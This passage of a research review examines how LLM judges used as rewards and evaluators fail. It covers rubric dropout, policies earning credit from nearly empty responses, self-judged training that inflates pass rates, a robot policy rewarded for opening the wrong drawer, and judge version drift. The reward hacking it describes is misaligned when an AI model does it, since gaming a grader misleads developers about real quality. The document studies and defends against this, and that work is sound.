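On HealthBench prompts, the strong medical policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24, perhaps because its answers grew less on these prompts, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8. The paper links the weaker effects on this benchmark to its better-balanced criteria, which give 22.5% of the weight to avoiding faults. But the policy never trained on those criteria, and the judges who gave this rating didn't see them, so their balance can't explain the smaller drop.

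Mahmoud's team acknowledges three main limits. The reference judges are language models and may share errors with the verifiers. Each set-up had only one training run, so the results don't show how much they would vary by chance. And the evidence that the rubric's weights caused the decline is correlational. Retraining the policy with more weight on avoiding errors would test that explanation directly.

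### Rewarding a random part of the rubric

When the same criteria count at every training step, a policy can keep earning reward from the same shortcut. To counter this, *Rubric Dropout* proposes ignoring a random share of each rubric's criteria when calculating the reward at each step, while always keeping at least three. The training program scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, because the training algorithm compares them with one another. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra grading.

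The experiments trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini graded the training answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided reference scores on the hard part of HealthBench for medicine and on ResearchQA for science. Without dropout, the 8B medical policy's reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it rose to 72%. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

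The table gives the average reference score late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

| Policy and field | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

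Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. With 50% dropout, the 8B science policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Judged against the reference judge, GPT-4o-mini still wrongly credited 30% of the criteria, compared with 37% without dropout. Stopping training at the right moment would have helped more, since the best reference score without dropout was 67.5, ten points above the late average with 50% dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who has no reliable way to tell when to stop.

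The medical gains are small enough to be chance. Two runs of the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout had late averages of 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. Most of the other set-ups had only one run. The science gains at 8B are larger and more convincing, but they also need repeating.

The reason dropout helps is uncertain. Dropout adds noise to the reward without changing which answers score higher on average, and the noise is greater when an answer's lead depends on one criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group on a single criterion with weight 6, and another leads on six criteria with weight 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers have an average lead of 3, but the standard deviation of the lead is 3.0 for the first and 1.2 for the second. Noise slows learning, so dropout might slow the learning of a trick that satisfies one criterion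 more than it slows a broad improvement. The paper presents this explanation only as an intuition.

By the same reasoning, dropout should be less effective against a trick that satisfies several similar criteria at once. If three criteria repeat the same requirement, 50% dropout removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant, block dropout, groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a whole. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the reported comparisons, but the largest gain came from the 4B medical set-up, where an earlier pair of runs favoured ordinary dropout.

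Dropping too many rubric criteria can also do harm. With 60% dropout, the 8B medical policy scored slightly below the one trained without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good. Dropout also can't add criteria that were missing from the original rubric.

### Credit for answers with no content

Training against an LLM grader can fail even when the grader has a known correct answer to compare against, rather than only a rubric. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct received the question, the correct answer and the policy's response, and had to decide whether the response matched. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and no longer attempted a solution, but the grader kept marking them correct.

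The team then tested ten short texts with no useful content on several graders and five sets of questions. On a set covering many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted these texts 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted them less than 1% of the time, although both accepted them more often on at least one other set. These models are all old now, so the rates are weak evidence about current graders.

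A policy can gain reward from such an error even if exploiting it doesn't always work. The most successful empty text got credit from Qwen2.5-72B 70.5% of the time. If a policy solved half the questions and the grader marked its real attempts correctly, its average reward would be 0.5 for real attempts and 0.705 for always writing the empty text, so training would favour the empty text.

Larger graders were often more vulnerable than mid-sized ones, and asking a grader to reason first or taking the majority of several verdicts sometimes increased the vulnerability. Leaving the question out of the grader's prompt, and giving it only the correct answer and the response, made it much less vulnerable.

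To correct the error, Zhao and colleagues trained two new graders on examples of it. They started with 160,000 graded responses and added 20,000 made by cutting newly written solutions down to their first sentence, all labelled incorrect. The new graders almost never accepted the ten test texts, which were not in the training data. On one set of questions, the larger grader accepted some of them about 5% of the time.

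This repair did not make the graders too strict in general. The smaller grader, with 7 billion parameters, agreed closely with human judgments on 500 ordinary responses (kappa 0.90). So a developer who knows about a specific artifact can sometimes remove it with little effort. But this repair targets nearly empty responses, and a wrong answer with plausible working is much harder to reject.

### Judges that have no reference answer

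Without an answer key, the judge must decide by itself whether a response is right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and used the known answers only to check the results.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B answered the questions, judged its own answers, and then trained on pairs in which it had accepted one answer and rejected the other. Its accuracy was deliberately kept low with a restrictive output format that suppressed its reasoning. During training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control experiment that rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the gap between accuracy and the judge's pass rate did not widen, so the judge's reward caused the inflated pass rate in the main experiment.

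The size of the possible gap depends on how often the policy is wrong. If a is the policy's accuracy,

pass rate = a × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

A judge's pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so the gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed 100% minus the accuracy. With an accuracy of 20%, the gap can reach 80 percentage points, and Zhou measured 74. When the policy could reason, its accuracy was about 84%, which limited the gap to 16 points, and the measured gap was about 9. The 74-point gap therefore depended on the policy's low accuracy when it could not reason. However, policies are also often wrong on difficult questions, for which developers may have no reference answers.

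Judges that weren't used in the training also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after it. The share accepted rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B, and from 57% to 77% for Qwen3-14B. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that all had to agree still accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training, averaged over three runs. When Zhou trained the policy against such a panel, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. These results support the earlier warning that combining graders doesn't help with errors they share.

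A judge told to recompute the solution and reject doubtful answers still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, with the policy's answer still in view, it accepted 1.2%. The judge, Qwen3-4B, could solve 93% of these problems when its reasoning was not suppressed, so it could have checked the answers, but seeing a plausible answer first seems to have kept it from doing so.

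A judge that solves each problem without seeing the policy's answer in effect writes its own reference answer. This works only if the judge can solve the problem, and if a program or the judge can easily tell whether two answers match. In a programming experiment, this method made a 1.7B judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. When Zhou trained a policy with such a judge, none of about 380 wrong answers got credit, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

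Zhou repeated the original experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. Three of five runs showed clear inflation and two showed none, so a researcher who did only one run could easily have concluded that there was no problem. This is a reason for caution about all experiments with one run per set-up, including the main ones by Mahmoud and colleagues.

### More successes and more of one failure

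A policy can exploit a grader even while its true success rate rises. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of a robot against a written instruction. The simulator recorded which drawer moved. The policy's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points.

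| Training reward | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real robot: success | Real robot: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of completed tasks | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with other objects put back | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on the simulator's own record raised success but barely changed wrong-drawer failures, so success on this task could rise without a matching rise in those failures. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, produced the same problem as Robometer. The policies were trained only in simulation, but they showed the same pattern on a real robot arm, in 120 trials for each reward.

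Robometer would have passed an ordinary audit. If one success and one failure are drawn at random from the starting policy's attempts, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. If the failure is a wrong-drawer attempt, that figure is only 54%, close to chance. The overall figure is high because wrong-drawer attempts make up just 17% of the failures. In comparisons with the other failures, most of which make little progress, Robometer scores the success higher about 91% of the time.

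The formula for KL-penalised training explains the rise. As in the three-answer example, training multiplies each attempt's probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). When the KL penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. The formula therefore predicts that successes and wrong-drawer failures would both become more common, while low-scoring failures would become less common.

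If every attempt had the average score for its type, setting β to 0.5 would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. This rough calculation is close to the measured result. Wrong-drawer failures could increase without Robometer scoring them above successes, as long as it scored them above most of what the policy was already doing.

Luo and colleagues turn this into a check that a developer can make before training. The developer runs the starting policy once, labels each outcome and compares the average scores of the different outcomes. In a second task, the robot had to stack one of two cubes on a block, and the right cube depended on its position. The check for this task compared the scores of stacks using the wrong cube with those using the right one. The check gave the right prediction in all nine studies, seven of them before training began. In the one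 stacking arrangement that it flagged, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts.

The fix is to have the simulator return every object the instruction does not name to its starting position after each attempt, then render new images for Robometer to score. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no reward, because that drawer looks untouched. On the drawer task, this worked about as well as training on the simulator's own record.

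The repair needs a simulator, but a developer could adapt the check to written answers by sorting the starting model's bad answers into types and comparing the average score of each type. The evidence so far comes from two robot tasks. The check also requires the developer to anticipate the harmful type of failure, and the starting model to produce it often enough to give a reliable average.

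## Replacing a judge with a newer version: the same texts scored twice

In the training runs above, the grader stayed the same while the policy changed. Developers also replace their graders, because providers release new models and withdraw old ones. A developer can see what a replacement changes by having both judges score the same texts.

### Three ways a new judge can differ

Suppose an old judge and three possible replacements score five texts out of 10. The scores are invented.

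| Text | Old judge | Replacement that adds a point | Replacement that changes the order | Replacement that gives one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Average | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Top two | A, B | A, B | B, D | five-way tie |

If the developer keeps the top two texts, an extra point for every text makes no difference. With a fixed pass mark of 6, it does matter, because text D would now pass. Changing the order puts D in the top two instead of A, but the average stays at 5.8, so a developer who compared only averages would miss the change. When every text gets a 7, the selection depends on how the program breaks ties, and a random choice would keep A and B only one time in ten.

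Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, call these three classes of change *origin*, *order* and *resolution*. They write a judge's score for a text x as

score(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is a list of the judge's assessments of the text on criteria such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, b is a constant, and g is an increasing function that turns the total into a mark. Changing b moves the origin of the scale, while changing the relative weights can reverse the order of two texts. If g becomes almost flat, the judge gives nearly every text the same mark, even when its assessments of them differ.

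### Three upgrades and 348 research proposals

To test the common assumption that newer judges are stricter, Zhang and Yang chose three pairs of open-weight models and fixed the exact weights of each model. In the Qwen and Mistral-Small pairs, the newer model is an update of the same size. In the third pair, Gemma 4 is a new generation and slightly larger than Gemma 3. They preregistered the study, fixing their prompts, measures and analysis code for each stage before they saw any of that stage's scores.

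The judges scored 348 machine learning research proposals, based on conference submissions from 2022 to 2026. Human reviewers had already rated the proposals and identified flaws in some. The researchers set aside 48 proposals as an anchor set, with 12 clean proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. The other 300 formed a wider pool, though the pool results for Qwen and Gemma cover only 220 of them.

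The table shows how much the average score changed, in standard deviations. Separation is the difference between a judge's average scores for clean and flawed anchors, divided by the spread within those groups.

| Upgrade | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Separation, old and new | Change in top-30% selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88, 3.17 | 37% |
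| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00, 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73, 0.24 | 59% |

Qwen's change is mainly one of origin, and it is about the same size on both sets. Gemma's is less clear. The 95% confidence interval for the pool runs from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter, and the shift on the anchors is no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. (Two of the paper's appendices call Gemma's shift lenient, which conflicts with the averages it reports.)

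Gemma's average combines two opposite changes. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. The order of the proposals also changed, probably for the better, since the new Gemma's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A developer could reasonably prefer the new Gemma but should not mix its scores with the old version's.

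Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool proposals the same score, so its higher average describes the change poorly. It still responded to the content of the proposals, writing a specific justification for each one. When the researchers asked it only to list defects, it listed an average of 8.75 for flawed anchors and 8.0 for clean ones, whereas the old version had listed more for the clean anchors. The new version could detect some difference in quality, but its scores reflected little of that difference.

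The failure also depended on the prompt and the task. Changing the sampling temperature did not help. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the standard deviation of the new Mistral's anchor scores from 0.31 to 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the old version. On 48 pieces of code, half with a deliberately added bug, the new version was much more lenient than the old one but still separated good code from bad. A prompt that works with one version of a judge may fail with the next, even if the new version still works on other tasks.

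### Comparing a judge with itself

To compare two judges' rankings, Zhang and Yang use Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of texts. If there are no ties,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. In the invented example, the five texts make ten pairs. The replacement that changes the order agrees with the old judge on six and reverses four, so tau is 0.2. The replacement that adds a point has a tau of 1.

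As in the audits, some of the disagreement may be noise, so Zhang and Yang had every judge score the pool a second time.

| Pair | Old version with itself | New version with itself | Old version with new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Gemma | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.18 |

In all three pairs, the old and new versions agreed less with each other than either did with itself, so the upgrades changed the rankings. The difference is small for Qwen and large for Gemma. The old Mistral judge was already unreliable. Its top-30% selection changed by 38% when it scored the same pool again, and this inconsistency probably accounts for much of the 59% change after the upgrade.

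The exact size of the version effect is uncertain. The paper attributes 12 percentage points of the change in selection to the upgrade for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. But subtracting each pair's average same-version change from the figures in the earlier table gives roughly 10, 20 and 40 points respectively, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Why recalibration does not restore individual scores

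Zhang and Yang tested whether converting old scores to the new scale could correct for an upgrade. They fitted a straight line to the two versions' scores for 24 anchor proposals and applied it to other proposals. They had decided beforehand that the line must remove at least two-thirds of the difference in average score, and it did not do so for either Qwen or Gemma. For Qwen, it turned a shift of 0.18 standard deviations into one of 0.20 in the opposite direction. For Gemma, it increased a negligible shift of 0.06 to 0.74.

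The anchors caused part of the problem. The old Gemma had scored all of them between 6 and 8, which is too narrow a range for estimating a slope. When the researchers fitted the line to 80 proposals from the pool instead, it typically removed 81% of Qwen's average shift but only 25% of Gemma's.

Individual scores were harder to correct. Even a line fitted to the whole pool reduced the standard deviation of the differences between old and new scores by only 7% for Qwen and 3% for Gemma. This can happen when the new judge weights the criteria differently. Suppose the old judge gives soundness and novelty equal weight. A proposal with 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty gets a 6, and so does one with 4 for soundness and 8 for novelty. If the new judge gives soundness a weight of 0.7 and novelty 0.3, their scores become 6.8 and 5.2. No formula that uses only the old score can produce both numbers,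 because both proposals started with a 6.

The evidence for this explanation is much better for Gemma than for Qwen. When the judges scored the pool again, the differences for individual proposals were fairly repeatable for Gemma (a reliability of 0.81, where 1 is perfect) but not for Qwen (0.25). Most of the variation left after recalibration for Qwen was therefore probably random, so no conversion rule could have predicted it.

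Zhang and Yang also rescored the 24 proposals with the most unusual score differences between the two Gemma versions. Shortening these proposals or removing their rhetoric barely changed the differences, so length and tone don't seem to be the cause.

Sunkavalli found a similar limit in essay marking. He compared five pairs of model versions from the Claude, Nova and Llama families, and marking severity changed in every pair, by up to 133 points on the 1,000-point scale. In a report on students' progress, the largest change would have looked like a sharp decline in their writing. Calibration on human-marked essays reduced that false decline to 0.1 points, but the judges still disagreed about individual essays.

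### Giving both versions the same facts

The newer model might score a proposal differently because it knows more about the subject. If so, giving both versions the relevant facts should bring their scores closer together. To test this, the researchers had a model from another family extract a list of neutral facts from each proposal, then gave the same list to both versions. As a control, they also tried lists of general facts about the research area, with nothing specific to the proposal.

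The table shows the difference between old and new versions in standard deviations, ignoring its direction.

| Pair | Proposal only | With facts about the proposal | With general facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Gemma | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The proposal's own facts closed little of the gap, and general facts seemed to close more. Zhang and Yang conclude that having a list mattered more than what was in it. Averaged over the two pairs, their results rule out a benefit of more than about 0.14 standard deviations from the proposal's own facts.

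This is fair evidence that missing context alone doesn't explain the gap, but the fact lists covered only about 5% of the flaws reviewers had found. The researchers also tried short lists of defects based on the reviewers' comments, which covered 29%. These narrowed the gap for Qwen but had almost no effect for Gemma, and a preregistered repeat with Mistral found no benefit. Evidence chosen by an expert might work better, but the researchers didn't test that.

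The two versions also seem to respond to different features of a text. Another language model compared their written reasons for proposals whose scores had moved by at least one point. The reasons were essentially the same in 46% of these cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In most of the other Gemma and Mistral cases, the versions cited different defects. The formula above is therefore probably too simple, because it assumes that both versions assess a text in the same way and differ only in how they turn those assessments into a score. The percentages depend on one model's comparisons, which the researchers did not check against human readers.

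An upgrade can also change how easily a judge is misled. When the researchers attached a list of another proposal's defects to a clean proposal, the old Qwen lowered the score by 0.95 points on average and the new Qwen by 0.30.

### A test before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose a test that uses about 200 calls on anchors from the same kind of task. The developer asks three questions in order and stops at the first warning sign.

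| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge lost resolution? | More than half its scores are identical, or its separation is below 0.30 | Withhold the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | Tau between the versions is lower than each version's tau with itself | Rescore the old texts, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | The versions disagree on more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions | Calibrate the scores on the anchors |

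The researchers ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 without changing its thresholds. Each model scored the 48 anchors three times, for a total of 288 calls. GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations, but its separation was still good, at 3.11. The models disagreed on whether to accept 12.5% of the anchors, where acceptance meant a score of at least 6. The researchers concluded that the scores needed calibration.

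A larger check on 220 pool proposals supported the finding that the scale had moved. GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.73 standard deviations, and the models disagreed on 33% of decisions. Calibration on the anchors reduced the disagreement to 19%, but it couldn't change which proposals were in the top 30% because the calibration rule never reversed the order of two scores.

The trial applied only the thresholds for separation and disagreement. The order test would have given a warning, because tau between the two models on the anchors was 0.85, while GPT-5.4 had a tau of 0.89 with itself and GPT-5.5 had 0.92. The procedure would then have required rescoring the old texts. The same happens with Qwen and Gemma, and Mistral fails the resolution test, so none of the four pairs with measured baselines would reach the third question. The order test is therefore too sensitive as written and needs some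 margin for small changes in ranking.

The sample is also small for decisions near a threshold. A disagreement of 12.5% is only six anchors out of 48, and four would have been below the 10% limit. Zhang and Yang recommend a larger check in such cases. Their tests suggest that about 24 anchors are enough for a judge that works normally, if the set includes both clean and flawed texts. Sunkavalli's smaller check, which compares old and new marks for 20 essays, detected four of the five changes in severity he studied. Detecting the smallest change would have required about 100 essays.

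Zhang and Yang set their thresholds partly by convention and formalised them only after seeing some of the data. They tried the test on one other hosted pair, a cheaper and a more capable DeepSeek model. The more capable model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient, and the test again indicated that calibration was needed, but they did no larger check. Hosted models also give weaker evidence than open-weight ones, because a provider can change how it runs a model without announcing it.

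These five pairs refute the claim that newer judges are always stricter. They can't show how often an upgrade goes wrong, because the researchers didn't choose them at random from all the upgrades that developers make. Even in a random sample, one collapse in five pairs would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 70%. Switching to another model family may be even riskier. When Zhang and Yang compared judges from different families on the same pool, 40% to 77% of the top-30% selection changed.

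### Whether newer judges are more accurate

Developers usually upgrade a judge because they expect better judgments. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested that expectation with eight judges. Four were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and four were successive releases from the developer MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. The tests included three sets of paired answers (LLMBar, PandaLM and Chatbot Arena) and 200 answers with three possible grades.

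Only the upgrade from the 1.7B to the 4B Qwen3 model clearly improved accuracy. It raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set designed to mislead judges, and by a smaller amount on Chatbot Arena. No other step between neighbouring models made a statistically significant difference on the three paired sets after correction for the 18 tests. Each MiniMax release scored within 2.2 percentage points of its neighbours. On PandaLM, the 32B Qwen3 model did no better than the 1.7B one (77% and 78%).

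The larger and later models were less sensitive to the order of the answers. On LLMBar, swapping the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 15% of MiniMax-M2.7's. An upgrade can therefore reduce an artifact without making it negligible.

The MiniMax upgrades may still have changed verdicts despite these results. The statistical test compares the number of pairs that only the old judge got right with the number that only the new judge got right. If an upgrade corrects 50 verdicts and makes 50 correct ones wrong, accuracy stays the same although 100 verdicts have changed.

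Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) looked for such losses directly in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. Their judges rated from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage was to a search query, and the researchers compared these ratings with human ones. They changed the model while keeping two prompting methods fixed. In one, the judge graded the passage directly. In the other, it rated how well the passage answered a fixed list of questions about the topic, and a program derived the grade from those ratings.

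The table shows how often the judge's grade exactly matched the human grade on one of the two test collections.

| Upgrade | Direct grading: old, new | List of questions: old, new |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8%, 35.6% | 39.0%, 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8%, 54.1% | 52.1%, 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 to 3.7 Flash | 48.3%, 45.0% | 49.8%, 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58.1%, 42.8% | 47.9%, 15.2% |
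| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B | 42.8%, 36.1% | 15.2%, 56.4% |

The same upgrade could help with one prompt and hurt with the other. Random variation is unlikely to explain the Gemini Flash results, since repeating those runs three times changed the match rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. GPT-5 Mini's match rate fell sharply under direct grading, but its correlation with human grades fell only from 0.61 to 0.56. Much of the drop may therefore come from a change in strictness, which calibration could partly correct.

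Under direct grading, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1, but it misgraded 5.7% of the cases that the older version had graded correctly. These new errors matter to a developer who relies on past scores.

### An old judge and newer answers

Keeping the old judge avoids all these changes, but the models it grades will keep improving. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied judges trained specifically to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. They trained some judges on answers from older, weaker models and others on answers from newer, stronger ones, then tested each judge on both kinds of answer. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, so the judge could not learn to prefer one model's style.

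The table shows accuracy on difficult mathematics problems that the judges had not seen. A judge had to choose correctly in both presentation orders, so independent random guesses would be right 25% of the time. All these judges were trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of good and bad judgments.

| Judge | Trained on old answers: old, new | Trained on new answers: old, new |
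|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4%, 33.9% | 39.6%, 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 56.4%, 54.9% | 57.2%, 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 68.6%, 65.4% | 66.3%, 69.7% |

Judges trained on old answers did worse on new ones, but this may be because newer models' mistakes are harder to spot. Before this training, the same three models were also 3 to 5 percentage points less accurate on the new answers. Comparing judges on the same new answers gives better evidence that training on old answers had become outdated. Training on new answers instead of old ones raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points in the table, and by 7.6 points for Ministral-8B with a combination of two training methods.

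Retraining did little harm to accuracy on the old answers, except for Mistral-24B, which lost 2.3 points. Giving the old judge some extra training on new answers takes fewer resources than retraining it fully. Singh and colleagues write that this brought two of the three judges close to the accuracy of fully retrained judges on new answers, but their published accuracies show all three still about 4 points behind.

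New questions could be a bigger problem than new answers. The Mistral-24B judge trained on new answers scored 79.1% on unseen answers to questions from its training data, but only 69.7% on unseen questions. The results show that a judge's accuracy can change while its weights stay fixed, although all of these judges are small models from 2024 and early 2025, and a larger one might do better.

### Changing the judge during training

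None of these studies replaced a judge partway through a reinforcement learning run, but the training algorithm suggests what would happen in simple cases. Under group relative policy optimisation, a new judge that adds one point to every answer would raise the reward curve by a point but leave the updates unchanged. If it gives every answer the same score, the policy gets no signal about which answers are better. If it ranks the answers differently, it can push the policy away from answers that the old judge rewarded.

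In a related experiment by Zhang and Yang, a separate model revised 40 proposals over six rounds in response to a judge's comments. A fresh scoring showed an average improvement of 0.30 standard deviations. To check whether the revisions merely suited that judge, the researchers had judges from another model family compare them with general revisions made without the first judge's comments. The revisions that used the comments scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher (95% interval −0.17 to 0.30).

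The experiment therefore found no clear sign that the revisions exploited one judge's peculiarities, although it could rule out only an advantage of about 0.26 standard deviations or more. Six rounds of revision are also much weaker optimisation than hundreds of updates to a policy's weights. A policy that has learned to exploit one judge's peculiarities might score much lower under a new judge, even if its answers are just as good.

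## Telling judge drift from model drift, and what to record

Suppose a company has an LLM judge score a sample of its assistant's replies every day, and one month the average score rises. The assistant may have improved or the judge may have changed, and you can't tell which from the average alone. *Drift* is a change in scores over time from either cause. The company can start to separate the two by having the judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of texts, called an anchor set.

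In this invented example, the judge gives marks from 1 to 5.

| | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live replies | 3.60 | 3.90 | +0.30 |
| Anchor texts | 3.40 | 3.65 | +0.25 |

The anchor texts haven't changed, so the rise of 0.25 in their marks must come from the judge. If the judge also became 0.25 more lenient on live replies, only 0.05 of the rise in live marks comes from the assistant improving. That 0.05 could easily be noise. With 100 anchors whose changes in mark have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the assistant's improvement would run from about −0.05 to 0.15, even if the live averages were exact.

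### When the subtraction fails

The calculation assumes that the judge's marks moved equally on both sets. But a new judge can be stricter on weak texts and more lenient on strong ones, as the new Gemma was. Suppose a new judge raises the marks of good replies by 0.40 and those of poor replies by 0.10. The average mark on an anchor set with equal numbers of each would rise by 0.25. If 90% of live replies are good, their average would rise by 0.37 even with no change in the assistant. An observed rise of 0.30 would therefore mean that the assistant had become slightly worse.

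How harshly a judge marks can depend on the quality of the reply, even when the judge hasn't been upgraded. On two of four English essay sets, Sunkavalli found that all 11 judges became harsher, relative to human markers, as the essays got better. One set showed no such pattern and another showed the reverse. If two versions of a judge have different patterns, the difference between their marks will also depend on quality. The anchors should therefore resemble the live replies in quality, subject and length.

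A developer who saved last month's replies can avoid the assumption by having the new judge score a sample of old and new replies. The difference between the two average scores is the assistant's change on the new judge's scale. With either method, a higher score could come from easier questions rather than a better assistant, unless the old and new replies answer the same questions.

### A test that can run continuously

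A live service needs constant checking, and ordinary significance tests are unsuitable for that. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a method that limits the total risk of a false alarm however often the developer looks. It has four steps:

1. The developer collects anchor answers with human scores, has the judge score them all, and records the average gap between judge and human.
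2. At regular intervals, such as every fifth live answer, the current judge rescores one anchor chosen at random.
3. A program places bets that the gap has changed, and its winnings measure the evidence.
4. A separate monitor checks whether live scores have fallen, and a rule compares the timing of the two alarms.

In the third step, all scores lie between 0 and 1, and the program converts each gap to g = (judge's score − human score + 1)/2. A value of 0.5 means exact agreement. For each criterion, one account bets that the judge has become harsher and another that it has become more lenient. Both start at 1. After each rescored anchor, the program multiplies the first account by

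1 + λ × (baseline − g)

and the second by the same expression with the sign of the bracket reversed. The baseline is the average g at the start, and λ is the stake, which the program sets using earlier results only.

If the judge hasn't changed, g averages out at the baseline and the expected multiplier is 1, whatever the stake. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that an account ever reaches a value B to at most 1/B, however many checks are made. With five criteria and two accounts for each, setting the alarm at 100 gives each account at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the whole test at most 10%.

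If the baseline is 0.50 and the judge becomes harsher by 0.2, g falls to 0.40. With λ = 1, the first account then grows by 10% per anchor and passes 100 after 49 anchors, or about 245 live answers. Real gaps vary from text to text, and smaller changes take longer to detect.

Because the human scores are fixed, only a change in the judge can move the average gap. Subtracting the human scores reduces the noise from differences in quality among the anchors, and shows whether the judge has moved towards or away from human opinion. But old labels may no longer reflect that opinion. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses 1.26 million comparisons between fixed model versions to argue that people's standards for language models have risen. A new judge that looks too strict compared with old labels may therefore match what people expect now.

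In Li's main experiments, a cheap judge scores every live answer and a strong judge scores about 30% of them. The monitor raises a system alarm if the estimated average for any criterion and topic falls more than 0.05 below its normal level. Since the estimate relies on the strong judge, that judge becoming harsher can trigger the alarm when nothing is wrong with the system. The verdict is therefore "judge" if the anchor alarm comes before the system alarm or within a set number of answers after it (the guard window). The verdict is "system" only if there has been no anchor alarm by the end of that window.

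### How well the test separates the two

Li simulated streams of 1,200 answers in which the judge changed after answer 300, with 60 runs for each condition. The texts came from HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies with human ratings, and from a similar set of summaries. In one change, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and gave slightly higher scores. In the other, the model stayed the same but its prompt became stricter. Li calls the first change a silent version bump, although it was a deliberate switch between two named models.

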